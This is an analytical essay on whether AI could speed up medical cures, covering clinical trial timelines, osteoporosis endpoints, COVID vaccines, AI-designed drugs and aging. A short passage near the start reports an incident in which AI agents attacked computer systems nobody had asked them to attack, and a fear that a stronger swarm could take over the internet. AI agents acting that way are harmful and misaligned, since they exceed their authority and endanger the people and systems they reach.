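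These are short posts, and most of them don't discuss what AI equivalent to a country's worth of tireless geniuses could do. They are stronger evidence against the ten-year date than against the original forecast, which counts only from when such AI exists. But the people who wrote them know how long it takes to test a drug, and testing time is the forecast's weakest point.

Results so far don't settle whether medicine can advance this fast. Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026) reports that in August Amodei conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) judged that even the most advanced models could not yet produce miracle treatments. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports that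 after the share sale in November, Amodei said that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time. Anthropic's founders say their work can cut the writing of a clinical trial report from months to minutes, but the trial still has to be run first.

Other laboratory leaders share the general hope. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind regards advanced AI as the ultimate tool for scientific discovery. On a World Economic Forum podcast that also featured Amodei, Hassabis said the world would be in "uncharted territory" once AI could match people at almost everything. That is a good reason to put little weight on any particular date. Agreement among these leaders is also weak as independent evidence, because they build similar systems and gain from the same expectations.

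### Why expect cures soon and still slow down

Amodei's September essay repeats the 5-to-10-year forecast but also calls for slower progress in AI, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

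Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check their work. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, because researchers can now learn a lot from existing models.

His forecast is consistent with his proposal because the forecast concerns how soon cures would follow powerful AI, while the proposal concerns how fast to build more capable systems. A person can expect cures within a decade and still accept a short delay to make survival more likely. Assuming each year of slowdown delays cures by a full year, a two-year slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1.5 percentage points, twice the rough figure for one year. For someone who puts that probability at 5%, the slowdown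 would have to remove just under a third of the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully companies build their systems and how governments oversee them. Bostrom's timing model also treats the risk as something people can reduce. Both men therefore favor some delay if the risk is high enough and the extra time does enough good. But Amodei knows how much a few years can matter to a family, and he opposes stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

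The slowdown could also delay cures by less than two full years, because biologists could keep using existing models and trials already under way would continue. The length of the delay depends largely on how capable AI has to be to produce the cures. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to keep improving after it becomes powerful, but he expects each improvement to speed up science less, because experiments and other practical constraints would increasingly limit progress. Some critics think he underestimates how far a much more intelligent system could get around those constraints.

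If Amodei is right, systems weaker than superintelligence would produce most of the cures, and delaying superintelligence would cause far fewer than 62 million deaths a year. But Bostrom expects such systems to do little to lower death rates in the short term. Anyone who cites Amodei's forecast as a reason to launch superintelligence quickly has to explain why the weaker systems he describes would not be enough.

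## The case that trials and institutions would set the pace

Amodei's forecast depends on human trials becoming much shorter. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, expects AI to design better drugs but doubts that this alone would shorten trials. She thinks trials are slow for reasons that have little to do with how good the drug is.

She was replying to Amodei's interview with Patel, and she quotes Amodei as saying that trials might take one year. In the transcript, Patel gives the one-year figure, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Her objection still applies to Amodei, because his 2024 essay also allows about a year per drug.

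### Better drugs and faster trials

Teslo separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time the trial takes. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. If AI raised that to nine in ten, companies would get nine times as many medicines from the same number of trials, but each trial would last as long as before. Companies would still have to recruit a thousand patients at ten hospitals, ship them a drug that has to stay cold, and follow them long enough to see whether the drug helped or harmed them.

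If a drug spends five years in the laboratory and seven and a half in trials and review, AI that makes the laboratory work ten times as fast cuts the total only from 12.5 years to 8. The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi make the same point in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) about the tenfold speed-up in drug design promised for an Anthropic model.

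However, a higher success rate could bring cures sooner even if trials got no shorter. Patients are waiting for the first drug that works, and if researchers learn what to try next only when the last drug fails, each failure adds years. With five-year trials, the average wait is 15 years if one drug in three succeeds and 7.5 years if two in three do. The wait could still never be less than the length of one trial.

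Teslo also distinguishes large phase 3 trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early trials, which show researchers how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. If AI could predict with near certainty which drugs would work, confirmation might become a formality. Teslo doubts that AI can do this soon, because AI systems for drug development learn mostly from cells in dishes and from animals. The human data they lack comes from trials, so the systems can improve only as fast as trials supply it.

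*Clinic-in-the-Loop* (Teslo, 2026) uses the history of CAR-T therapy as an example. The first versions killed tumor cells very well in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. In studies that usually had fewer than ten patients, researchers counted the altered immune cells in the blood and found that they soon disappeared. The cells carried a signal that triggered them to attack but lacked a second signal that immune cells need to keep working. In 2011, a team at the University of Pennsylvania reported treating a patient with cells that had both signals. These cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months.

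This history partly supports Amodei. Immunologists had long known about the second signal, so a better designer might have included it from the start and avoided years of disappointing trials. But the team gave a very low dose and did not expect it to visibly affect the tumor. It is harder to see how anyone could have predicted from the literature that it would. Learning from treating patients can also be quick, since the cells peaked about four weeks after treatment.

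### Osteoporosis, where good predictions were not enough

Osteoporosis weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause, and researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will help. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of menopause. According to *Preclinical Rodent Models for Human Bone Disease*, a drug's effect on these rats has been an excellent predictor of its effect on women's bones. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases.

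The trials are still enormous because they have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare even among people with weak bones and depend partly on who happens to fall. A typical phase 3 trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Teslo counts only two drugs still in late-stage development for a disease that affects more than 10 million Americans. She concludes that companies stopped investing because proving that a drug works had become too expensive, even though the biology was promising.

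She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. About 92% of approvals in blood cancers, and about half in solid tumors, rested on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment, and the study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If this pattern continues, AI-designed cures will come first for diseases in which results show quickly and last for aging, on which Bostrom's 1,400 years depend.

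Investors may have left osteoporosis partly for reasons other than the cost of trials. Older drugs for it are cheap and work fairly well. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive any treatment. Few patients took up the newest drug, romosozumab, partly because it is expensive and has to be injected. Investors therefore had reason to doubt that another new drug would sell, even if it were cheap to test.

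Amodei's point that more effective drugs need shorter trials applies here too. Suppose 1.5% of the comparison group have a fracture each year. To detect a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures, researchers need to record about 630 fractures, which means following 12,000 people for nearly four years, much like a real trial. To detect a drug that prevents 80%, they would need only about 12 fractures, which a trial of 1,000 people would record in 16 months.

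Researchers often have to test a new drug against one that already works. Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard bone researcher, pointed out in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making the next improvement harder to prove. Suppose the comparison group takes an older drug that halves the fracture rate. A new drug that prevents 80% of fractures in untreated people would lower the rate by only 60% relative to that group, and there would be fewer fractures to count across the two groups. The trial of 1,000 people would then take about seven years. Researchers could finish in one year by recruiting 7,000 people, at a higher cost. McCarty thinks that cost need not limit progress in the long run, because trials will be worth paying for if AI can identify useful drugs.

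Another reason to keep trials large is that small ones can miss rare harms. Merck spent 12 years and about $1.6 billion in today's money on the osteoporosis drug odanacatib, which it tested in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but a later analysis showed an increased risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it. Animal tests that predict a drug's effect on bone strength well may not predict its effect on stroke risk at all. In a trial of 1,000 people, half of them on the drug, a rise in the stroke rate from 1% to 1.5% would mean two or three extra strokes, too few to distinguish from chance.

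### Twelve years to accept a bone scan

Companies could measure bone density, as doctors have since the 1980s, instead of waiting for fractures. In 2013, Bouxsein and other academics founded a group called SABRE to show that a drug's effect on density predicts its effect on fractures. Nearly every osteoporosis trial had already recorded density, so the group didn't have to invent a measurement or run a trial. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not accept the measure until December 2025.

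SABRE spent most of the first five years collecting data. It needed results from 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants, and many of the files had changed hands when companies merged or sold their drugs. Each transfer required legal negotiations. IFP reports that the group raised only about $2 million in over a decade and that its members did the work alongside their regular jobs. They first applied to the FDA in 2018, and the process took another seven years.

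The FDA had some reason to be careful. Fluoride had once looked like a good treatment because it increased bone density, but a major trial found that it didn't reduce fractures. It also made bone more brittle. IFP considers fluoride an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone. But a superintelligence might well design drugs that work in new ways, and an endpoint that researchers had tested only on older drugs could be misleading for those.

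The new endpoint will probably save more money than time. IFP estimates that a trial measuring bone density would need 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. But the rule the FDA (2025) announced requires measuring the change in hip density after 24 months, and the agency says fracture trials take two to five years.

A superintelligence could have done SABRE's statistics almost instantly, but the statistics didn't cause the long delay. It could also have drafted the legal agreements and the FDA application. The companies would still have had to agree to share their data, and officials to decide how much evidence was enough.

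Slow reforms like this one can also reduce the pass-through from earlier AI to earlier treatment. A four-year fracture trial that began in January 2024 would end in January 2028, the same month as a two-year density trial that began in January 2026. So if an earlier launch of AI had produced the drug two years sooner, patients might have gained nothing.

### Slow feedback from bodies and cells

*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, raises a more basic objection. Miller argues that AI learned to write and draw because it had billions of examples to learn from and people could judge its output immediately, and that medicine has neither advantage. He guesses that researchers have about 0.01% of the data they would need to cure aging, and a treatment's long-term effects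 can take years or decades to appear.

A reader, who claimed only that a quick cure for aging was plausible, replied that a superintelligence could produce the data itself. It could run trillions of experiments on small samples of living tissue, or test treatments on zebrafish bred to develop cancer within two to four weeks. It might also simulate the body from the atoms up. Miller answered that biology has no basic laws for calculating how a body will behave, and that these ideas would sound wildly speculative to medical researchers.

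Miller is right about slow diseases, but some treatments show results quickly. Doctors can see within days whether an antibiotic has cleared an infection, and within weeks whether a leukemia has gone into remission. His point about data is weaker because it describes how companies trained today's chatbots, while the systems Amodei has in mind would plan experiments and learn from the results. Miller also suggests spending the money that now goes into building superintelligence on aging research, which he says would increase that field's funding at least a hundredfold. But if slow feedback is the main obstacle, it would hold back those researchers too. They could run many more studies at once but would still have to wait for people to age.

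McCarty considers only laboratory work, not human trials, and thinks researchers can remove some causes of delay. Many experiments depend on *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes. A microbe from a salt marsh in Georgia divides in less than half that time, and switching to it or finding ways to copy genes without living cells could take a day or two off a week's work. Cheaper materials would allow more experiments. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. He would also like better tools for watching molecules change inside living cells, because most current methods give only a snapshot.

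He thinks people could make these improvements without AI but would probably make them faster with it. Some could be very large. A nonprofit called E11 Bio hopes to map all the connections in a mouse's brain for less than $100 million. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that the job would take $10 billion and 17 years. McCarty's examples support part of Amodei's case, since a clever system would first work on making experiments cheaper and faster. They offer less hope for the later stages. A biologist can switch to a faster-growing microbe, but human cells divide about once a day, and a drug eventually has to work in people.

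### Would working cures change the rules?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to reorganize their buildings and their work around the motors.

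Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles, and they cite the forecast of a century's progress in a few years as an example of that idea. It fits Bostrom's models better than Amodei's essay, which names clinical trials and legal rules among the obstacles. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, Miller's worry about feedback is justified, because treatments for slow diseases are among the hardest things in science to check.

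They are just as critical of people who say that trials take years without asking whether testing can become faster. They see finding the obstacle as only the "starting point". Their argument gives a reason to expect a lag, but they don't estimate how long cures would take.

Amodei replies that people chose today's rules in an era of drugs that "barely work and often have serious side effects", and that governments can drop much of the procedure if AI produces drugs whose benefits are obvious. He also told Patel that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop something that is clearly the best option and worth a lot of money. His example was the sale of advanced chips to China, which continues even though he thinks the case against it is clear to almost everyone in Congress. But buyers of those chips already know that they work, unlike buyers of an untested drug.

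Institutions can move at very different speeds. The FDA took seven years to accept a familiar bone scan, while regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. SABRE, the bone scan project, had little money and hardly anyone was in a hurry, so it is a poor guide to how governments would treat a cure for cancer. The vaccine makers had worldwide attention and ample public money, and hundreds of new drugs arriving together could not all expect the same.

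People will press for looser rules on a cure only once they believe it works. For a deadly disease, an early trial with a few dozen patients might convince them within weeks. A pill that would prevent dementia twenty years later could offer no such early evidence, only predictions, and these might be just as confident for pills that don't work. Epstein and Niazi make a similar distinction. They would let companies skip some patient trials for close copies of existing biological drugs, because companies can already answer most of the questions with laboratory tests, but would still require a patient trial for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a mechanism nobody has tested in people.

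### Where the three views part

Bostrom's models have no lag, Amodei expects one of five to ten years, and the skeptics think it could be longer, at least for slow diseases. Their disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact:

1. How much could a superintelligence learn about the human body without testing treatments on people? To do without a lag, it would have to learn nearly everything. Amodei needs it to learn enough that only a few candidates fail, while Teslo and Miller doubt that even this is possible without far more human data.
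2. How much better would the new treatments be than the best existing ones? The larger the difference, the shorter the trials could be.
3. For which diseases does a quick measurement reliably predict the outcome that matters? Amodei hopes that researchers will find such measurements even for aging. SABRE took 12 years to win acceptance for one that doctors had used for decades.
4. How quickly do regulators, companies and hospitals change when a cure seems close? The COVID vaccines support Amodei's answer, but nobody has seen institutions handle hundreds of urgent treatments at once.
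5. How much of the slow work is already under way? The more that data sharing, new endpoints and legal reform are advancing without superintelligence, the lower the pass-through.

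## Can AI shorten or replace human trials?

In 2025, an average new drug took ten years to go from its first human trial to approval, up from 8.9 years in 2024. An executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, gives these figures in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Small year-to-year changes may mean little, because IQVIA revises its numbers. Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, had put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years. Smaller samples can also give quite different figures. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies and gives a median of 7.9 years, in line with Amodei's 7 to 8.

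### Where the ten years go

Phase 1 trials usually take less than a year, except in cancer, rare diseases and a couple of other fields. Phase 3 trials averaged 2.8 years in 2019, up from 2.2 in 2010, according to IQVIA's research arm (IQVIA Institute, 2024). It considers figures for later years unreliable because many trials from those years had not finished. At the nine start-ups, the median time from the start of phase 2 to the start of phase 3 was 1.7 years, and approval took another 4.2 years.

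Drugs also wait between trials while companies analyze results, raise money and decide what to do next. The institute's 2024 report put this waiting at 45% of development time, ranging from 13% for rare cancers to 59% for infections and heart disease. A year later, Roland put it at 17 months, or about 15% of the total. The 45% covers all the time between one trial's main measurement and the start of the next phase, including any further follow-up of patients. Roland's figure probably covers less. The waits are getting longer again, by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

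The best figures on how long each stage of a trial takes come from Tufts University and appear in CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), a set of slides from a partnership between the FDA and Duke University. In phase 3 trials from 2021 to 2024, setup took about 15% of the time and closing the trial about 4%. The other 81% ran from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit, which includes both recruitment and treatment. If a trial recruits for 16 months and follows each patient for a year, this period lasts 28 months, because the last person to join also needs the full year.

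| Part of the process | Time it takes now | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a trial | About 15% of a phase 3 trial | Standard contracts and simpler rules; AI can write the documents |
| Recruiting patients | 16.3 months on average in 2025 | More hospitals, more money, looser entry conditions; AI can search medical records |
| Treating and observing each patient | Weeks to years | Stronger drugs and earlier measurements, down to the time the body takes to respond |
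| Closing the trial | About 4% of a phase 3 trial | AI could do nearly all of it |
| Waiting between trials | 17 months in 2024, or far more on the wider count | Money to prepare the next trial early; faster analysis and decisions |
| Review by the regulator | Usually 8 to 12 months in the US | Rules and staff; AI can check the data |

Giving the drug takes very little of this time, and waiting to see what it does takes longer. If a new lung drug needs three months of step-by-step dose increases in phase 1, 12 weeks of treatment per patient in phase 2 and a year in phase 3, then waiting for the body to respond takes up about 18 months of the ten years. Amodei's hope for much shorter trials is therefore reasonable for a disease like this one, though much less so for prevention or aging.

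Greater intelligence could remove some of the remaining eight and a half years directly. Companies substantially changed the plans of 82% of phase 3 trials from 2018 to 2021, 3.5 times on average. A better planner would avoid many of these changes, and it could also analyze data as they came in and have the next trial ready.

Much of the rest depends on money and on getting other people to agree. The average phase 3 trial now uses 106 hospitals and clinics for 737 patients, about seven patients each, and each site has to be signed up. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a company that took an average of 64 weeks to get from first contact with an American children's hospital to the first patient. Only four hospitals were involved, but much of the delay came from negotiation. Contracts took an average of 41 weeks and budgets 36, with some overlap. An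 AI could draft the contract in seconds, but the hospital would still need a reason to agree to it quickly. Teslo expects AI to help only slightly unless the rules change. She points to Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the regulator, and where people in the industry told her that dosing starts about twice as fast as in the United States.

### How often drugs fail

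The number of attempts matters as much as the length of each one. Three sets of figures give broadly the same picture:

| Share of drugs that succeed | CTTI, 2014–2021 | Norstella, 2014–2023 | IQVIA Institute, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 63% | 47% | 48% |
| Phase 2 | 31% | 28% | 39% |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 55% | 66% |
| Review | not given | 92% | 87% |
| All stages | about 8% | 6.7% | 10.8% |

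The middle column comes from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Phase 2 is the hardest stage to pass, and at an overall success rate of 6.7%, companies have to put about 15 drugs into trials for each one that reaches patients.

Some drug projects fail for reasons other than the drug itself. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells software for this kind of analysis, found that business decisions were the leading reason companies ended phase 3 trials early. Norstella adds that firms drop many drugs because rivals have beaten them to market or have a better drug. Better chemistry wouldn't change those decisions, though a superintelligence might avoid starting such projects.

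### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

Drugs designed with AI do unusually well in phase 1. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of molecules from companies built around AI passed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% success rate for the most recent three years. That figure covers only small companies and a fairly small set of drugs with verified AI involvement, but it is well above the rate for similar companies without AI.

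The advantage disappears in phase 2, where Roland found that AI-designed drugs succeeded about as often as other drugs. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that surveys the field, cites a success rate of about 40% from the 2024 analysis. That figure is based on only ten molecules, four of which succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The pattern makes sense given what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people absorb the molecule, how long it lasts in the body and whether it poisons them. AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps with the disease, which depends on someone being right about the biology. Most of the AI-designed drugs in Roland's comparison act on targets that researchers already knew.

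Better phase 1 results alone don't help much. If the phase 1 success rate in Norstella's figures rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, overall success would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Raising only the phase 2 rate to 75% would increase overall success to about 18%.

The most informative case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs until patients can't breathe. About 5 million people have the disease, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the researchers, describes the trial as the first clinical trial of a drug for which AI did both.

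Seventy-one patients at 22 Chinese sites received either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could blow out 98.4 mL more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL, BiopharmaTrend reports. A gap of almost 120 mL is large for a disease in which untreated patients typically lose around 200 mL a year. But each group had only about 18 people, and the uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlapped. Twelve weeks is also short. Another AI-focused company, Recursion, dropped a drug for a blood-vessel disorder of the brain in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm promising signs seen at 12 months.

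Insilico says its lung fibrosis drug took about 30 months to go from the start of the project to phase 1, perhaps half the usual time. Phase 1 began in early 2022 and the company announced the phase 2 results in late 2024, so those two phases took nearly three years, which is typical. AI saved two or three years before human trials began and no obvious time afterwards. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) mentions a phase 3 trial. Phase 3 trials for lung fibrosis usually treat patients for a year, so results are unlikely before 2028. Admilparant, a conventionally designed drug for the same disease, is further along, and its phase 3 results could come as early as late 2026, according to CHEST Physician.

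Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further than rentosertib. Schrödinger, a software company, and its partner Nimbus designed it using physics simulation and machine learning, and the drugmaker Takeda bought it. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and that it planned to apply for approval. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, since researchers already knew the target and an approved drug acts on it. About two years passed between the start of phase 3 and the announcement, but the main measurement came after only 16 weeks of treatment, so waiting for the drug to act in each patient accounted for little of that time.

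Another Schrödinger drug shows that prediction is still far from reliable. The company stopped developing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs.

Isomorphic Labs, the Google-owned company that Hassabis founded to design drugs with AI, has no human trial results yet. He had hoped to start its first trials by the end of 2025 but then moved the date to the end of 2026.

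No AI-discovered drug had completed clinical testing when the rentosertib results appeared in mid-2025. The field is young, and IntuitionLabs cites a count of only 67 such drugs among 6,147 in development, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence about what AI can do. The lack of faster trials is stronger evidence, because trials got longer in 2025 even as companies used more AI. Roland sees an effect from AI so far in small firms' success rates, but not in overall speed.

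### Eleven months for a vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had its vaccine authorized before the end of the year:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Manufacture and checks before the first injection | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
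| Early human trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the application | July 27 to November 30 | 126 |
| US review | November 30 to December 18 | 18 |

Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly faster and received British authorization on December 2. The nine months people often quote are counted from the first injection, not the sequence.

Design took only two of Moderna's 342 days, so a superintelligence that did it instantly would have saved little time. But the design relied on years of earlier work, which a superintelligence might have done much sooner. Researchers had already learned from related viruses how to hold the key protein in the right shape, and Moderna had already tested other vaccines of the same type in people. A completely new kind of treatment would have no such history to draw on.

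The Covid vaccine trials were fast for several reasons, some of which would be harder to repeat for other drugs. Companies planned each phase while the previous one was still running, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna recruited 30,000 volunteers in about three months, while an average trial takes 16 months to recruit far fewer. Regulators reviewed the data as it arrived. Rich countries could do all of this for other drugs if they were willing to pay, though probably not for hundreds at once.

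The rest of the speed came from the disease itself. Unlike heart disease and dementia, COVID-19 came in waves, and it was spreading so widely that Pfizer's trial recorded 170 cases within a few months, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. With a tenth as many infections, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long or ten times as many people.

Even during the pandemic, with the world's attention and plenty of patients, some drugs took more than three years to be authorized. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* examines treatments rather than vaccines and finds that they took between 92 and 1,154 days from the declaration of the emergency to US authorization. The dates suggest that the 92-day case was remdesivir, which its maker had already tested in people with Ebola. Trials took up to 909 days and review up to 271.

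### Six months for one baby

In August 2024 a boy named KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania with a faulty gene for a liver enzyme called CPS1. Without the enzyme, ammonia from digested protein builds up in the blood and damages the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru led a team in Philadelphia that designed a gene editor to correct the single wrong letter in his DNA. They tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and the FDA took one week to allow them to treat him. He received the first dose in February 2025, about six months after his diagnosis. He could soon eat more protein with less medication, and he went home that summer.

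A genetic test identified the DNA letter to change, so the team didn't have to work out what was wrong. A tool for making that kind of change already existed. The particles that carried the tool go mostly to the liver, where he needed the change. Doctors could follow the effect in his blood within weeks. Because he was likely to die or suffer brain damage without treatment, his parents and the FDA could accept large risks.

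Other inherited liver diseases share most of these advantages. A team could change only the part of the treatment that finds the faulty DNA letter and keep nearly everything else the same, so treatments for later patients should take less time to develop than the first. The diseases that cause most deaths have almost none of these advantages. Alzheimer's disease, for example, usually has no single faulty letter to correct, the brain is much harder to reach than the liver, and doctors can't tell within weeks whether a treatment has prevented dementia.

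### Replacing the patient with a model

Amodei would like regulators to start deciding now what evidence they would need before accepting simulations in place of some tests. His suggested uses for simulations include predicting how a drug moves through the body, choosing doses, predicting toxicity without testing in several animal species, and simulating the patients who would otherwise get a placebo.

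Using a model to predict how untreated patients would do could save a lot of time. In an ordinary trial with two equal groups, half the uncertainty about the result comes from the untreated group. If researchers knew exactly how untreated patients would do, they could get the same precision with a quarter as many patients in total. A trial with 16 months of recruitment and a year of follow-up would then need only four months of recruitment, cutting its length from 28 months to 16. But the model has to be accurate. In the rentosertib trial, a model that misjudged the placebo group by 100 mL could have wiped out most of the drug's apparent benefit or nearly doubled it. Recruiting more treated patients would not correct such an error.

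Replacing the treated patients as well is much harder. The model would have to predict whether the drug reaches the right tissue, whether blocking the target helps the disease, what else the drug does, and how all of this differs between patients and changes over years. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of receiving an antibody called TGN1412, although monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high. To predict that reaction, a model would have needed information about human immune cells that the monkey tests didn't provide.

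Simulating the body atom by atom is not a realistic substitute for human trials. A human cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms, and a standard simulation advances in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating one second of one cell therefore takes about 10²⁹ atom-steps. At a thousand operations per atom-step, the fastest supercomputers would need about three million years. A superintelligence would surely find shortcuts, but these would leave out some details, and we would need measurements to check whether those details matter.

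Current models that learn from data still do poorly on independent tests. "Virtual cell" models predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers switch a gene on or off. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders found that none of the seven deep-learning models they tested did better than deliberately simple methods, such as adding up the effects of two single changes to predict their combined effect. Similarly, when researchers in Linz reran a well-known contest for predicting the toxicity of chemicals in laboratory tests, the method that had won about a decade earlier was still among the best. Newer systems may have improved on both results, but these tests involve cells in a dish, and effects in a patient are much harder to predict.

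Progress has been slow partly because the most useful data are hard to access. Only 28.2% of recent phase 3 trials with an American site report plans to share data on individual participants, according to CTTI. Companies hold detailed records on many people who took drugs that failed, which are the cases needed to train a model. Money or a change in the law could make these records available without any advance in AI.

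Some of the missing knowledge may also be in data that researchers already have. People born with a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and few heart attacks, so companies had reason to think, before any trial, that a drug blocking PCSK9 would probably protect the heart. A superintelligence could look for thousands of such clues in genetic and medical records, and this is probably the best reason to think it could raise the phase 2 success rate. But the genetic evidence didn't show how much the drug would help people who started it at 60. To find out, Amgen ran a trial that followed more than 27,000 patients for about two years. The drug reduced the trial's main measure, a combined count of heart attacks, strokes and related problems, by 15%, far less than the reduction in people who had carried the broken gene all their lives.

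### How a superintelligence could earn trust

None of this rules out a system that predicts trial results almost perfectly. Today's models are poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and the phase 1 record shows that AI can already improve one kind of prediction that used to fail often. It is harder to see how anyone would know that the predictions were good enough to act on.

Regulators could test a superintelligence's predictions on trials that are already under way, without starting new ones. Companies started 5,318 trials in 2024, according to Roland, and if about as many finish each year, around 100 finish every week. The superintelligence could record its predictions for all the ongoing trials on the day it launched. If it then got 300 in a row right, regulators could be about 95% confident that its error rate on trials like those was below 1%. This might take a few months,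 even allowing for trials that end early or give unclear answers. Doctors could then begin to rely on the system far sooner than Teslo's argument suggests.

But the test would cover only trials like the ones already running. Most of those involve familiar types of drugs, and a superintelligence's best ideas would probably work in ways nobody had tried. Regulators could reasonably trust it to choose the dose of another cholesterol pill and still want human trials for the first drug of a new kind. Most trials are also too short to reveal a harm or benefit that takes ten years to appear.

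## How long would it take to show that a treatment for aging works?

Slow effects matter most for aging. Bostrom's 1,400 years and Amodei's forecast of a lifespan of about 150 both depend on treatments for aging itself. Testing such a treatment would take decades in some cases but not in others, depending on how old the participants are and how much the treatment does. Many people assume it would always take decades because participants take decades to grow old, and ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds medical research, gives this as the reason no such treatments exist.

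### Why curing one disease adds so little

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. In recent US life tables, about 0.45% of 50-year-olds die within a year, compared with about 9% of 85-year-olds. A drug that halved the death rate at every age would therefore give people the risk of someone eight years younger, but their risk would still double about every eight years. A 50-year-old, who can expect to live about 30 more years, would gain about 7 years.

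A cure for one disease does much less than that. Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, and lowering a 50-year-old's death rate by a fifth for life adds a little over two years. Published estimates of the gain in US life expectancy from eliminating all cancer are slightly higher, generally about three years, because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in middle age than in old age. Estimates for eliminating heart disease are generally three to five years. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, S. Jay Olshansky, who studies life expectancy at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compares curing diseases one at a time to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, where each mole is a disease and new ones come up faster the longer people live.

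Slowing aging would make a person's risk of death double less often as they get older. If a treatment that began at 50 made the risk double every 16 years instead of every 8, it would add about 16 years of life, more than twice the gain from halving the death rate from every disease at once. Reversing aging could add even more if people could repeat the treatment.

The years added by a treatment for aging might also be healthier than those gained in recent decades, when medicine became better at keeping sick people alive. Life expectancy in the United States rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women between 1990 and 2016, but *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that men spent about a quarter of their extra years in poor health, and women about a third.

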